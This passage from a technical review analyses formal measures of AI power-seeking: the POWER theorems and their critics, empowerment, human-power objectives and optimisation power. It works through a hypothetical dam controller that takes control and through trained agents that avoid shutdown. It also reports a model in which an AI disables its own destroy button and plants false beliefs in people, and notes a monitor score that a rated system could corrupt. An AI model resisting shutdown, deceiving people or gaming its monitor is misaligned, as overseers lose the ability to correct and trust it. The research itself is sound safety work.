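The second result is that keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. Thorstad objects that an agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them. The permutations matter only if the agent's designers could easily have given it one of them by mistake. He imagines someone who could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Only a quarter of the permutations of that person's values put helping first. Adding more crimes to the list would lower that share without making a decent person more likely to commit one.

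Thorstad raises related objections to the later theorems. Turner and Tadepalli rely on a conjecture about how rewards shape a trained agent's goals, and he says this conjecture needs its own argument. More recent results on trained agents concern avoiding shutdown, which is much less than disempowering humanity.

The street example is persuasive partly because we already know a lot about how people come to have decent values. It shows that counting permutations is not enough to predict behaviour, but it doesn't show that AI training is as reliable as a good upbringing. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad argues that a superintelligent system would need far less than perfect moral learning to see that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. That argument depends on what training achieves, which mathematics alone cannot settle.

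### How many outcomes is a dry town?

Thorstad's most direct challenge to equal counting is the *Dreamland Problem*. In Turner and colleagues' main example, Thorstad replaces the End state, which represents shutdown, with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. Each state there is a harmless activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of all the agent's other options, so the theorem now implies that most reward functions favour going there.

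Defenders of the theorem could accept this conclusion, but that would imply that designers could make an AI safe by offering it a Dreamland. They could instead say that a sophisticated agent would value all those states about equally, as if they were a single shutdown state. Thorstad finds the second reply more plausible, but it means that the number of states no longer predicts what the agent will do.

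The same problem arises in the dam example, even when nothing is added to the world. With four outcomes, three-quarters of the permutations favoured taking over, even when doing so broke the gate and made a dry town impossible.

Now suppose the gate has nine settings, each of which keeps the town dry but leaves the river at a slightly different level. If these count as nine outcomes, there are twelve in total. A dry town is the favourite under three-quarters of the permutations, so the majority now favours opening the gate. But a takeover might also let the controller choose which fields to flood. Dividing "farmland flooded" into 25 outcomes makes 36 in total, 27 of which require a takeover, and the majority switches back. The result depends on how the outcomes are divided, even though the dam stays the same, and this is called the *partition problem*.

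The result also depends on who or what controls the finer differences. If the weather randomly picks one of the nine river levels in the list of twelve, opening the gate is worth the average of their utilities. With independent, uniform utilities, that average beats the best result of a takeover only about 14% of the time. In this case, splitting the outcome makes opening the gate less likely, in line with Gallow's finding about chance.

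If the controller hardly cares about a few centimetres of river and values all nine dry outcomes equally, they act as one outcome and the original count returns. But assuming this breaks the symmetry condition, because a symmetric distribution must allow any two outcomes to swap utilities, including one of the dry towns and the flooded town. To exclude such swaps, someone has to say which outcomes the controller considers similar, and this is already information about its goals.

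Another reply is to compare options only by inclusion, that is, by whether one offers every outcome the other does. If taking over leaves the gate working and every setting available, it offers everything that opening the gate does, however finely one divides the outcomes. This avoids the counting problem, but it fails if the controller also cares how the town stayed dry, a possibility Gallow allows.

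A more promising reply is to distinguish outcomes by the features the AI uses to represent the world, since its goals can only concern those features. This would give a principled list of outcomes, but researchers would have to identify the features, and training influences them.

### Goals that fit the training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) replaces the set of all goals with those that training has not ruled out. This *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour was compatible with two goals, getting the coin and reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent went to the end of the level instead of to the coin.

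Krakovna and Kramar consider a trained agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down or continue. Their proof uses the fact that changing the rewards of states the agent never visited in training does not affect whether a goal is consistent with that training.

1. Take a compatible goal that makes shutdown optimal.
2. Choose a state that the agent could reach and keep revisiting, and swap its reward with that of shutdown.
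3. The agent can now collect the higher reward repeatedly by continuing, whereas it would receive the shutdown reward only once. Continuing is therefore better.
4. Each suitable state gives a different compatible goal that avoids shutdown.

If there are n suitable states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, so with nine suitable states the share is at least 90%. A state is suitable if its expected number of visits, with later visits discounted, is greater than 1. Suppose the agent takes three steps to reach a state and can then stay there. The discounted number of visits is 8.1 with a discount factor of 0.9, so the state is suitable, but it falls to 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, which is too low.

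Krakovna and Kramar list several assumptions that the result requires. The agent learns a goal, which is drawn uniformly at random from the compatible set. There are finitely many states and actions, no reward is negative, and the agent discounts the future only slightly. The agent cannot return from the new situation to any state it visited in training. The assumption about negative rewards matters because an agent that expected only losses from continuing would prefer to stop. The partition problem also remains, since describing the unfamiliar states more finely increases n.

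The assumption about unfamiliar states discards much of what the agent might have learned in training. Suppose the dam controller learned to open the gate when its only alternative was to wait. Its goal must rank a dry town above a flooded one, which leaves 12 of the 24 possible rankings. Six of these put a dry town first, so if the controller later gets the chance to take over and break the gate, half of the remaining rankings favour opening it, compared with a quarter before training. But if a dry town in the new situation counts as a different state from a dry town in training, training rules out no rankings of the new states, and the share is a quarter again.

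*The Veto Variable* (2026) observes that Krakovna and Kramar replace the idealisation that agents are optimal with the idealisation that they adopt some goal compatible with their training. A uniform choice among compatible goals could also be wrong in either direction. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking. An AI with such goals would behave well as long as it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, so it would earn high reward and training would strengthen those goals.

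*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) starts with an agent that does not resist shutdown, rather than with random goals, and examines how fragile that behaviour is.

### Turner's later doubts

Turner has become one of the sharper critics of applying his own theorems to trained systems. As *The Veto Variable* notes, he argues that trained policies do not optimise reward. In the training methods he discusses, reward controls how strongly each experience changes the network. A network trained with a reward function need not seek reward or have that function as its goal.

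In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner includes both of his power-seeking papers among "irrelevant counting arguments". He repeats an example in which a neural network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems, even though almost all the functions that fit those problems give wrong answers to the others. Counting these functions would lead one to predict that the network fails on new problems. That prediction is wrong because training doesn't choose evenly among the functions that fit.

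One reply to the post was that the people known for such arguments do not endorse versions that count functions. A better version might count a network's possible parameter settings, since many settings can produce the same behaviour. Turner accepts that this is more relevant, but doubts that anyone understands those settings well enough to count them.

His criticism is narrower than the title suggests. He argues against the idea that ordinary language-model training, followed by light tuning on human feedback, will produce AIs that secretly pursue their own goals. He explicitly excludes systems that people deliberately train to be autonomous, as a dam controller might be. He still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that decide by comparing outcomes they care about.

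### What would settle the disagreement?

Evidence from trained systems is relevant to the choice of default. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to value the keys themselves, and collected them while ignoring the chests. Like the CoinRun agent, it acquired the wrong goal, but one closely connected to what its designers had rewarded. A symmetric distribution over all goals gives no reason to expect such a connection. But these agents were simple, and their behaviour doesn't show how often training gives a more capable system a goal that favours taking control.

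Thorstad also asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. The refusal is evidence that the model can recognise an obviously bad plan, but weaker evidence about what it would do with real power. *The Veto Variable* calls it an open empirical question whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a cost.

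Defenders of the symmetric default as a prediction would have to show that training leaves an AI's preferences about unfamiliar situations almost unconstrained. They would also need to specify which outcomes the AI's goals distinguish, and show that it could gain power without sacrificing more than the power is worth under most of those goals. Critics would need evidence that training reliably produces goals that don't favour a takeover, even when an opportunity arises that training never covered. Showing that goals are not random would not be enough, since training might make power-seeking more likely than a random draw would.

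The amount of evidence needed depends on the decision. Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent AI seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. Precautions can therefore be justified even if nobody can show that catastrophe is the default outcome.

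## What does empowerment hold fixed, and whose power does it measure?

Empowerment avoids the dispute over which goals to count, because its formula contains no goals. It measures how much information an agent's actions could carry to its later observations. The calculation needs a probability for each action and uses the probabilities that give the highest result.

### Mutual information and channel capacity

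The definition comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon developed in 1948 to study communication over noisy lines. The *entropy* of a quantity Y, written H(Y), measures uncertainty about Y in bits. It is log₂ N if Y has N equally likely values, and 0 if its value is certain. *Mutual information* is the amount by which learning X reduces that uncertainty on average:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

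where H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains after learning X.

A *channel* is a list of probabilities p(y | x), each giving the chance that the receiver gets y when the sender transmits x. These probabilities stay the same however often the sender uses each signal, but the mutual information does not. *Channel capacity* is the largest mutual information that any mix of signals can produce:

C = max I(X; Y)

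where the maximum runs over all distributions p(x).

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv applied this idea to agents in *Empowerment*, the 2005 paper that introduced the measure. They treat an agent as a sender whose messages arrive at its own sensors. If A is a sequence of n actions and S is the sensor reading after the last one, the agent's n-step empowerment is the capacity of the channel from A to S. Kiefer (2025) explains in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* that this holds the probabilities of observations given actions fixed and varies only the distribution over actions. The baseline is therefore everything the agent might do, weighted to convey as much information as possible.

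Suppose the dam controller has taken over and can produce any of the four outcomes. If it picked each one a quarter of the time, learning its choice would remove all 2 bits of an observer's uncertainty about the outcome, so its empowerment is 2 bits. A controller that always keeps the town dry conveys 0 bits, because the outcome is never in doubt. One that keeps it dry 97% of the time, and picks each other outcome 1% of the time, conveys about 0.24 bits. Both controllers still have 2 bits of empowerment, because they can produce any of the four outcomes.

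This can be useful for safety, since an AI's score doesn't fall just because it has behaved well so far. But the weights need not match what a sensible agent would do. If the controller could only wait or open the gate, its empowerment would be about 0.76 bits. That figure comes from giving waiting a weight of 46%, and a controller that waited that often would flood the town on about two occasions in five.

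Mutual information is the same in both directions, so calculating it from records of what an agent did and saw cannot reveal which caused which. If the controller opens the gate only before storms, an open gate will be correlated with muddy water in its records even if the gate has no effect on the mud. *Empowerment*, a 2013 introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani, therefore uses the probabilities that would result if someone set the action independently of everything else. The 2005 paper describes an agent whose actions are set this way as having "free will".

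### Horizon, sensor and knowledge

When the controller is switched on, its empowerment depends on the calculation's time horizon and on what the sensor registers. The example assumes that any flood comes immediately after waiting, and that the valley is still dry just after a takeover.

| What the sensor registers | Bits after one choice | Bits after both choices |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the town is flooded | 0.76 | 1 |
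| Which of the four outcomes has occurred | 0.76 | 2 |
| The outcome and who controls the dam | 1.43 | 2.51 |

After one choice, a sensor that registers only the valley gives the same reading whether the controller has opened the gate or taken over, so removing the takeover from the controller's actions would leave the score at 0.76 bits. After both choices, the takeover raises the score to the sensor's maximum, which is 1 bit for a sensor with two possible readings and 2 bits for one with four. The sensor in the last row also distinguishes a dry town under the controller from one under normal management.

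Klyubin and colleagues deliberately define what an agent does by what it perceives. Turning a page with the left hand or the right has the same result if the agent sees only the page, but different results if it can feel its hands. In another of their examples, a neurosurgeon notices that you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire. This ability adds nothing to your empowerment if you never perceive an effect. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes empowerment as a measure of the options that are both available and visible to an organism.

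Options whose effects an AI cannot sense can still be dangerous, even though such options are of little use to an animal choosing where to go. If the controller's only camera shows whether the town is flooded, the controller has 1 bit of empowerment after a takeover, and its ability to flood the farmland adds nothing. Installing a second camera would raise the score without giving the controller any new effect on the valley. Someone assessing an AI can instead choose what the sensor covers. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, do this with a matrix that selects which parts of an agent's future state count.

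An agent's empowerment can depend as much on what it knows as on what it can do. Suppose one lever opens a gate and another shuts it, and a fault swaps them at random overnight. A controller that knows which lever is which has 1 bit of empowerment over the gate, but one that doesn't know has 0 bits, because each lever opens the gate half the time. Salge and colleagues report the general rule that average empowerment is at least as high with full knowledge of the current state as with partial knowledge, and at least as high with partial knowledge as with none.

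Most calculations also assume that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance, which is called *open-loop* control. Under *closed-loop* control, the agent can react to what it sees. In 2013, Salge and colleagues expected the choice between them to make little difference in most cases, although they cited an example in which feedback increased empowerment. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) adopts the closed-loop version because it is more general. It uses *directed information*, which counts, at each step, only what the actions so far convey about the next observation.

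### Swapped options and the comparison with POWER

Since empowerment is a single number, an impact penalty could be based on how far it falls. Krakovna and colleagues considered this and pointed out that such a penalty would miss some side effects. If an agent replaces the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, it loses some reachable states and gains others, so its empowerment may stay the same.

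The same can happen at the dam. Suppose an action removes the controller's ability to keep the town dry or flood it, but lets the controller drain the reservoir or flood the farmland instead. The controller's empowerment is 1 bit both before and after, so the penalty is zero. Relative reachability checks each state separately and gives a penalty of 1/2, because two of the four states are no longer reachable. Krakovna and colleagues say that an agent that maximised empowerment would avoid irreversible side effects but would also have an incentive to interfere. They could not see how to define an empowerment-based measure that avoids this incentive.

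With uniform rewards, POWER and empowerment rank the actions in the simplest version of the dam the same way. After waiting or opening the gate, the controller has no choices left, so its empowerment is 0, compared with 2 bits after a takeover. The POWER scores were 0.5 for waiting, 0.5 for opening the gate and 0.8 for a takeover. But if only keeping the town dry matters, opening the gate has as much POWER as taking over. Empowerment doesn't depend on the goal, so it is still 2 bits higher after a takeover than after opening the gate.

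Dividing the outcomes more finely also affects the two measures differently. If the sensor distinguishes 25 ways of flooding the farmland, there are 28 outcomes. POWER with uniform rewards rises from 0.8 to 0.97 and cannot exceed 1. Empowerment rises from 2 to 4.8 bits, and further division would raise it without limit. The partition problem is therefore worse for empowerment, although a fixed sensor makes the division explicit.

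Turner and colleagues object that empowerment requires an arbitrary horizon and may not converge as that horizon grows. They give an environment in which the score depends on whether the horizon is odd or even. This happens, for example, to an agent that can go from a hub to either of two rooms but must return to the hub on the next step. From the hub, it has 1 bit of empowerment at odd horizons and 0 at even ones. POWER does approach a limit as its discount factor approaches 1.

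They also describe two environments with the same empowerment at every horizon but different amounts of control. A simplified version has two early rooms and two final rooms. In the first layout, the agent's choice of early room determines the final room. In the second, the agent chooses each room freely. Empowerment is 1 bit at each stage in both layouts because a single sensor reading can show either of two rooms. But if the left early room and the right final room each contain a reward of 1, the agent can collect both only in the second layout. POWER is higher in the second layout for most distributions over goals.

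Having the sensor record the whole route fixes this case. The first layout then allows two routes, so empowerment is 1 bit, and the second allows four, so it is 2 bits. The 2005 paper already permits such a sensor, and Turner and colleagues mention a similar fix. They still prefer POWER for Markov decision processes because it uses optimal value, which accounts for the agent's discount rate.

### When the AI becomes part of the background

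The same formula can measure the power of the people around an AI, with their actions as the input to the channel. The calculation then holds the AI's policy fixed but lets the person take any action. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues average over the AI's possible actions, weighted by its policy, to get the probability of each next state given only the person's action.

Suppose the controller has taken over the dam, and a resident can send the controller one of four requests, one for each outcome. If it grants every request, the resident has 2 bits of empowerment. If it keeps the town dry whatever she asks for, she has none. A change in the controller's policy alone can therefore lower her score from 2 bits to 0, while the controller's own empowerment stays at 2 bits. People can score high today even if an AI could take all of their power away tomorrow.

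Several researchers have proposed that an AI should keep human empowerment high. Salge and Polani suggested this in 2017 as part of a replacement for Asimov's laws of robotics. Turner and colleagues cite work in which agents that maximised a person's empowerment were helpful, while agents that minimised it behaved as adversaries. But Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Yang and colleagues in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27–56% of randomly generated environments.

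Human empowerment has the same sensor problem. The controller could ignore all four requests and keep the town dry, but let the resident choose among 16 patterns of lights on the dam wall. She would then have 4 bits of empowerment, twice as much as when the controller granted every request. An AI that maximised her empowerment would give her the lights, even if she cared only about the water.

### Counting the goals a person could attain

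In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) bring goals back into the measure. They score a person's chances of attaining each goal on a list, without trying to find out which goal she has. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive a similar measure from explicit conditions. They define a person's *capability* for a goal recursively. It is 1 if the goal already holds, 0 if the process has ended without the goal being attained, and otherwise the expected capability in the next state multiplied by a discount factor. Without discounting, capability is the probability of attaining the goal.

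The person's *individual power* combines these capabilities:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where C(g) is her capability for goal g, the sum runs over all listed goals, and ζ is the exponent that determines how much reliability counts. A person who can attain any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits.

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from several conditions. Relabeling the goals or adding an unattainable one must not change the score. Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power, which requires ζ to be above 1, and they suggest 2. The logarithm makes power add up across unrelated situations, so 2 bits in one and 1 bit in another total 3 bits.

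More than one formula for capability meets these conditions, and Heitzig and Potham describe theirs as a pragmatic choice of the simplest. Treating all goals alike also brings back the partition problem, since splitting "farmland flooded" into 25 goals raises the score of someone who can attain every goal from 2 to 4.8 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a badly chosen level of detail or list of goals could lead to "wishful thinking", and suggest that a weighted sum could replace the plain one as evidence about people's real goals comes in. At the dam, if the list contained only the goal of a dry town, the resident would have 0 bits both under a controller that granted every request and under one that always kept the town dry.

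### People's expectations

Measures of individual power also depend on a model of how people behave. Empowerment assumes that a person could use every option in the most informative way. Heitzig and Potham instead allow for habits, mistakes, social norms and limited knowledge of what others will do. In the 2025 version, a person chooses what to do by assuming that the AI will take the worst action it has not publicly ruled out, but the AI calculates her chance of success from what it will actually do.

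Suppose the dam's controller would grant any request, whether or not it commits to doing so. Without a commitment, the resident assumes the worst, sees no reason to prefer one request over another, and picks at random. Her chance of attaining each goal is then 1/4. With ζ = 2, the sum is 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4, so her power is −2 bits. If the controller commits to granting requests and she otherwise acts rationally, she asks for what she wants and her power is 2 bits.

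The pessimistic assumption isn't meant to be realistic. Heitzig and Potham chose it to give an AI that maximises human power a reason to make commitments and label its buttons. Their model of human error has a similar purpose. Suppose a person chooses from a menu of k options, with the odds of picking the right option rather than any particular wrong one equal to e^β to 1. Individual power is highest at

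k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

which is about 19 options when β is 3 and ζ is 2. An AI that maximised empowerment would keep adding options. In another model, where people make mistakes 10% of the time, the AI waits for an order and one confirmation before it acts.

Some results are less welcome. For most parameter values in one model, the AI lets people pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently remove the power its help gives them. Heitzig and Potham also expect that such an AI might give people false beliefs about one another when those beliefs make their goals easier to attain. They note that the AI does these things only when doing so raises aggregate human power as the formula measures it, and they leave open whether these effects are undesirable. That defence depends on how well the formula measures power, and they call for independent attempts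 to break the approach.

To deal with bystanders, they combine people's scores so that losses to the least powerful count most. At one setting, if two people have 1 bit each, reducing one to 0 is worse than leaving both unchanged, no matter how much the other gains.

### From attainment to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power with empowerment through a third quantity, *goal revelation*. This is the mutual information between a person's goal and the course of events, or how much an observer could learn about what she wanted by watching what happened. They treat the goal as one of N equally likely candidates, no two of which can come true together, and prove that

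floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from actual actions ≤ empowerment

Imagine an observer who guesses that the person's goal was whichever one came true. This guess is correct at least as often as the person succeeds. If it is usually correct, the outcome leaves little uncertainty about her goal, and a standard result called Fano's inequality limits how much. Revelation is therefore at least

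log₂ N − h(P) − P log₂(N − 1)

where P = 1 − 2^I/N is the highest error rate compatible with individual power I, and h(P) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability P. The floor is 0 if P is as high as the error rate of random guessing. The next inequality holds because a goal can affect events only through the person's actions. The last one holds because her actual behaviour is one of the patterns of action over which empowerment takes its maximum.

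Five policies for the dam controller show how much the quantities can differ. In each case, the resident always asks for the outcome she wants, there is no discounting, and ζ is 1. All columns except the second are in bits.

| Controller's policy | Average chance of attaining a goal | Individual power | Floor | Revelation | Resident's empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants every request | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
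| Grants a request 90% of the time, otherwise picks another outcome at random | 0.9 | 1.85 | 1.37 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Always keeps the town dry | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps the town dry and offers 16 light patterns | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Always grants the wrong request, by a fixed rule | 0 | −∞ | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the second row, individual power is higher than empowerment. This is consistent with the chain, which starts with the floor rather than individual power. Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is at least as high as empowerment for a fully rational person making a single choice, if ζ is 1 and each outcome is a goal.

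The light patterns show why high empowerment doesn't guarantee revelation. The resident could convey a great deal through the lights, but the patterns have nothing to do with her goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this gap can be arbitrarily large. In their example, a person has four goals and three time steps. An interface with seven useless switches gives her 9 bits of empowerment, while an interface that lets her attain any of the goals gives only 3.7.

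High revelation doesn't guarantee attainment, as the last row shows. Suppose the controller floods the town when the resident asks for a dry one, and follows a similar rule for the other requests. An observer who knows the rule can work out exactly what the resident wanted, so revelation is 2 bits, but the resident never gets it. Mutual information depends only on whether different goals lead to different outcomes, so swapping the results among the requests leaves it unchanged.

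Her attainment is zero only because, in the model, she keeps asking for what she wants. If she discovered the rule, she could ask for whichever outcome produced a dry town, and her individual power would rise to 2 bits. Her empowerment is already 2 bits because it is calculated as if she could use any request. Both numbers are correct, but empowerment measures what the interface would allow someone who had mastered it, while individual power measures what it gives the person in the model.

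The middle link in the chain doesn't hold in reverse either. A child who sends requests at random affects the valley without revealing a goal, because no goal guides the choices. Even deliberate behaviour doesn't fully reveal a person's goal if several goals lead to the same actions. If a hundred goals produce only two observable kinds of behaviour, watching someone reveals at most 1 bit about their goal.

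### How often the measures disagree

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 environments with 50 states each. In each state, a person chose among eight actions, whose random effects led to one of five outcomes. Any outcome could be the person's goal, and the person always took the action most likely to achieve it. The measures agreed on the best state about half the time.

The chain held in all 50,000 states. Average empowerment was 0.585 bits, average revelation 0.497 and the average floor 0.274. The same state ranked highest on both empowerment and revelation in 57.8% of the environments, and on both revelation and the floor in 41.8%. Two random picks from 50 states would match only 2% of the time, so the measures are clearly related. On average across environments, the state with the highest floor ranked at the 96th percentile for revelation.

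But the rank correlation between empowerment and revelation fell as the environments grew, from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. The simulations also excluded the two failures that the useless lights and the wrongly granted requests illustrate. Real interfaces contain many details that nobody cares about, so these figures probably overstate how well empowerment would track people's ability to get what they want.

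Individual power avoids both faults, but an AI has to calculate it from a model of what people would do if they had goals they may not have. Records of actual use cannot supply this. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore offer another lower bound on revelation that a monitor could estimate from records. It compares p, how often people attain the goal they are pursuing, with q, how often an outcome would satisfy a randomly chosen goal:

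revelation ≥ p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For the controller that grants 90% of requests, p is 0.9 and q is 0.25, so the bound is again 1.37 bits. For the one that always grants the wrong request, p is 0 and the bound is still 0.42 bits, because failing more often than chance is also informative. A monitor therefore also has to check the success rate and needs a record of which goal each person was pursuing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the bound only for monitoring, since a system rewarded for its own score would have an incentive to corrupt the measurement.

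## What default distribution does optimisation power need?

Optimisation power, like the bound for monitors, compares success with what chance would have produced, but for a single result. Anyone using the measure therefore has to supply probabilities for the outcomes that could occur without the agent's efforts.

### Counting bits

The definition in *Measuring Optimization Power* needs both the agent's ranking of outcomes and a *measure*, which sets how much each outcome counts. With finitely many outcomes, the simplest measure counts each one once. Suppose an agent gets the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good, so the agent scores log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits.

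*Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces the count with a default distribution. The optimisation power of an outcome x is then

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

where P is the default probability. An action with uncertain results gets the average score of the outcomes it might produce.

Suppose the dam's controller prefers a dry town and ranks the other three outcomes equally. If it opens the gate, its score depends on how likely a dry town was by default. That probability is 0.1 if the controller is idle, 0.25 if all four outcomes are equally likely, and 0.82 if nobody installed the controller. The table also includes controllers that have other goals and take over the dam to achieve them.

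| What the controller wants and gets | Bits against an idle controller | Bits against a uniform count | Bits against no controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry town | 3.32 | 2 | 0.29 |
| Flooded town | 0.15 | 2 | 2.47 |
| Flooded farmland | Infinite | 2 | Infinite |

Deliberately flooding the town scores almost nothing when the default is an idle controller, because the town would probably have flooded anyway. Anyone who used this default to look for dangerous optimisation would miss the attack. The same flood scores 2.47 bits when the default is a world with a human operator.

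The scores are infinite because both of those defaults give flooded farmland a probability of zero. Replacing the zero with one in a million would make the score about 20 bits, and one in a thousand would make it about 10. For outcomes that nobody expected, the score therefore depends mostly on a guess about how unlikely they were.

A uniform count avoids infinite scores but brings back the partition problem. Dividing "farmland flooded" into 25 outcomes raises the score for a dry town from 2 bits to 4.8. The other two defaults avoid this problem because the 25 outcomes would split the original outcome's probability between them.

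The formula uses only the final outcome, so under every default, a controller that takes over and then keeps the town dry scores the same as one that just opens the gate. *Measuring Optimization Power* also mentions scoring a plan by how few of the possible plans have at least as high an expected utility, but this doesn't separate the two controllers either. Two of the six plans at the dam guarantee a dry town, so opening the gate and taking over to keep the town dry both score log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

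In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky observes that people give obvious solutions a high probability, even ones a chimpanzee could never find, because their own minds produce them without noticeable effort. By that standard, a machine that does what any competent person would do has achieved very little. Yudkowsky thinks this is one reason people say that AI has made no progress. The dam controller gets only 0.29 bits for the same reason when the baseline is a human operator instead of an idle machine.

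It also matters which optimiser gets the credit. When the chess computer Deep Blue wins a hundred games, one can credit its programmers once for writing the program, or credit the program separately for each game.

### Rankings and utilities

A ranking leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. Securing the middle outcome gives a utility of 3, while an even gamble between the best and the worst gives 2 on average. But the gamble scores an average of 0.79 bits of optimisation power, while securing the middle outcome scores 0.58.

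Rankings are also hard to combine over time. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that a ranking of states lets us compare two histories by their worst or median moment, but doesn't let us add the moments up. The choice of which moment to compare is another free parameter.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore looks for a measure that uses utilities, but utilities have no natural scale or zero point. Doubling all of an agent's utilities, or adding 100 to each of them, doesn't change its choices between gambles. A score that changes when this happens depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale or zero point.

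One attempt, adapted from Alex Altair's 2012 proposal, divides the gain in expected utility by the size of the default expected utility. In the dam example, suppose a dry town is worth 1 and every other outcome 0. With the idle controller as the baseline, opening the gate raises expected utility from 0.1 to 1, so the score is 0.9/0.1 = 9. If a dry town is instead worth 2 and every other outcome 1, the gain is still 0.9, but the default expected utility is 1.1, so the score drops to about 0.82.

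*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to remove this dependence by measuring every utility relative to that of the worst possible outcome. It calculates how much the default expected utility exceeds this minimum, and the share of the excess that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The score is the negative logarithm of that share. Doubling the utilities or adding a constant to them doesn't change the score.

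Unfortunately, the score depends on what is on the list of outcomes, including things that cannot happen. With the original utilities, the worst outcome at the dam is worth 0. The whole excess comes from the chance of a dry town, so opening the gate scores 0 bits. Now add an outcome with utility −1 that has no chance of occurring under any action. The dry town's share of the excess becomes

(0.1 × 2)/(0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.18

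and the score jumps to 2.46 bits. If the impossible outcome has utility −99, the score is 3.31.

Under the formula in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, adding a terrible outcome moves the score up towards the one from rankings alone, which is 3.32 bits here. The paper states instead that a terrible enough addition can make the score arbitrarily low. The objection still holds after this correction, because an outcome that cannot happen still changes the score, and a sufficiently terrible one removes almost all the influence of the utilities. Measuring utility from the default instead of from the worst outcome doesn't help, because the default's excess over itself is zero and the formula would divide by it.

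### Descriptions of the world

Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, also arrives at a measure in bits, but starts from description length. An efficient code gives short descriptions to likely things and long ones to unlikely things, as Morse code uses a single dot for the common letter E. In an ideal code for a probability distribution m, the description of x takes −log₂ m(x) bits.

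Wentworth picks a distribution that treats good outcomes as likely, whether or not they are. For a builder, this could be a code in which worlds with a finished house have shorter descriptions than worlds with piles of lumber. Building the house then shortens the description of the world. In general, one can set

m(x) = 2^u(x)/Z

where u(x) is the utility of x and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A description of x takes log₂ Z − u(x) bits, so maximising expected utility is exactly the same as minimising the average length of the description.

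In the dam example, a dry town takes 1.32 bits to describe and any other outcome takes 2.32. The average is 1.32 bits if the controller opens the gate and 2.22 if it waits, so opening saves 0.9 bits, which is also the gain in expected utility. If a dry town were worth 10 instead of 1, the controller would make the same choices, but opening would save 9 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that the equivalence between bits saved and expected utility gained holds but gives no useful unit for optimisation, because multiplying the utilities by a constant multiplies the score by the same constant.

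Wentworth acknowledges the free scale and uses the equivalence to explain what an agent is aiming for. The average description length is the entropy of the world plus the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the world and the code's distribution, which is the number of bits wasted by using a code designed for a different distribution. An agent that maximises utility therefore makes the world more predictable, or more like a particular model, or both. Measuring how much the agent achieved still requires comparing the result with a default.

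### What a utility-based measure can be

A follow-up to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, posted in August 2023, asked whether any formula could do better. It listed six conditions:

- Small changes in the default, the action's results or the utilities produce small changes in the score.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing.
- Adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing.
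- An action with the same expected utility as the default scores 0.
- An action with a higher expected utility gets a higher score.
- A random mixture of two actions scores the weighted average of their scores.

The ranking-based measure fails several of these conditions. The example with utilities of 0, 3 and 4 breaks the fifth. The dam example breaks the fourth, because waiting scores 0.33 bits on average even when waiting is the default. The town sometimes stays dry by luck, which scores 3.32 bits, and a flood never lowers the score.

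The follow-up proves that a measure meets all six conditions only if it has the form

OP = (expected utility of the action − expected utility of the default)/k

where k is a positive unit that may depend on the default and the utilities but not on the action. So the conditions can be met, but only by expected utility with a new zero and a new unit. The follow-up also had a seventh, informal condition, that the measure should be interesting and not weird, and specifically that it should not just repeat expected utility. The proof is good evidence against finding a measure that meets all seven, although a clever choice of k remains possible.

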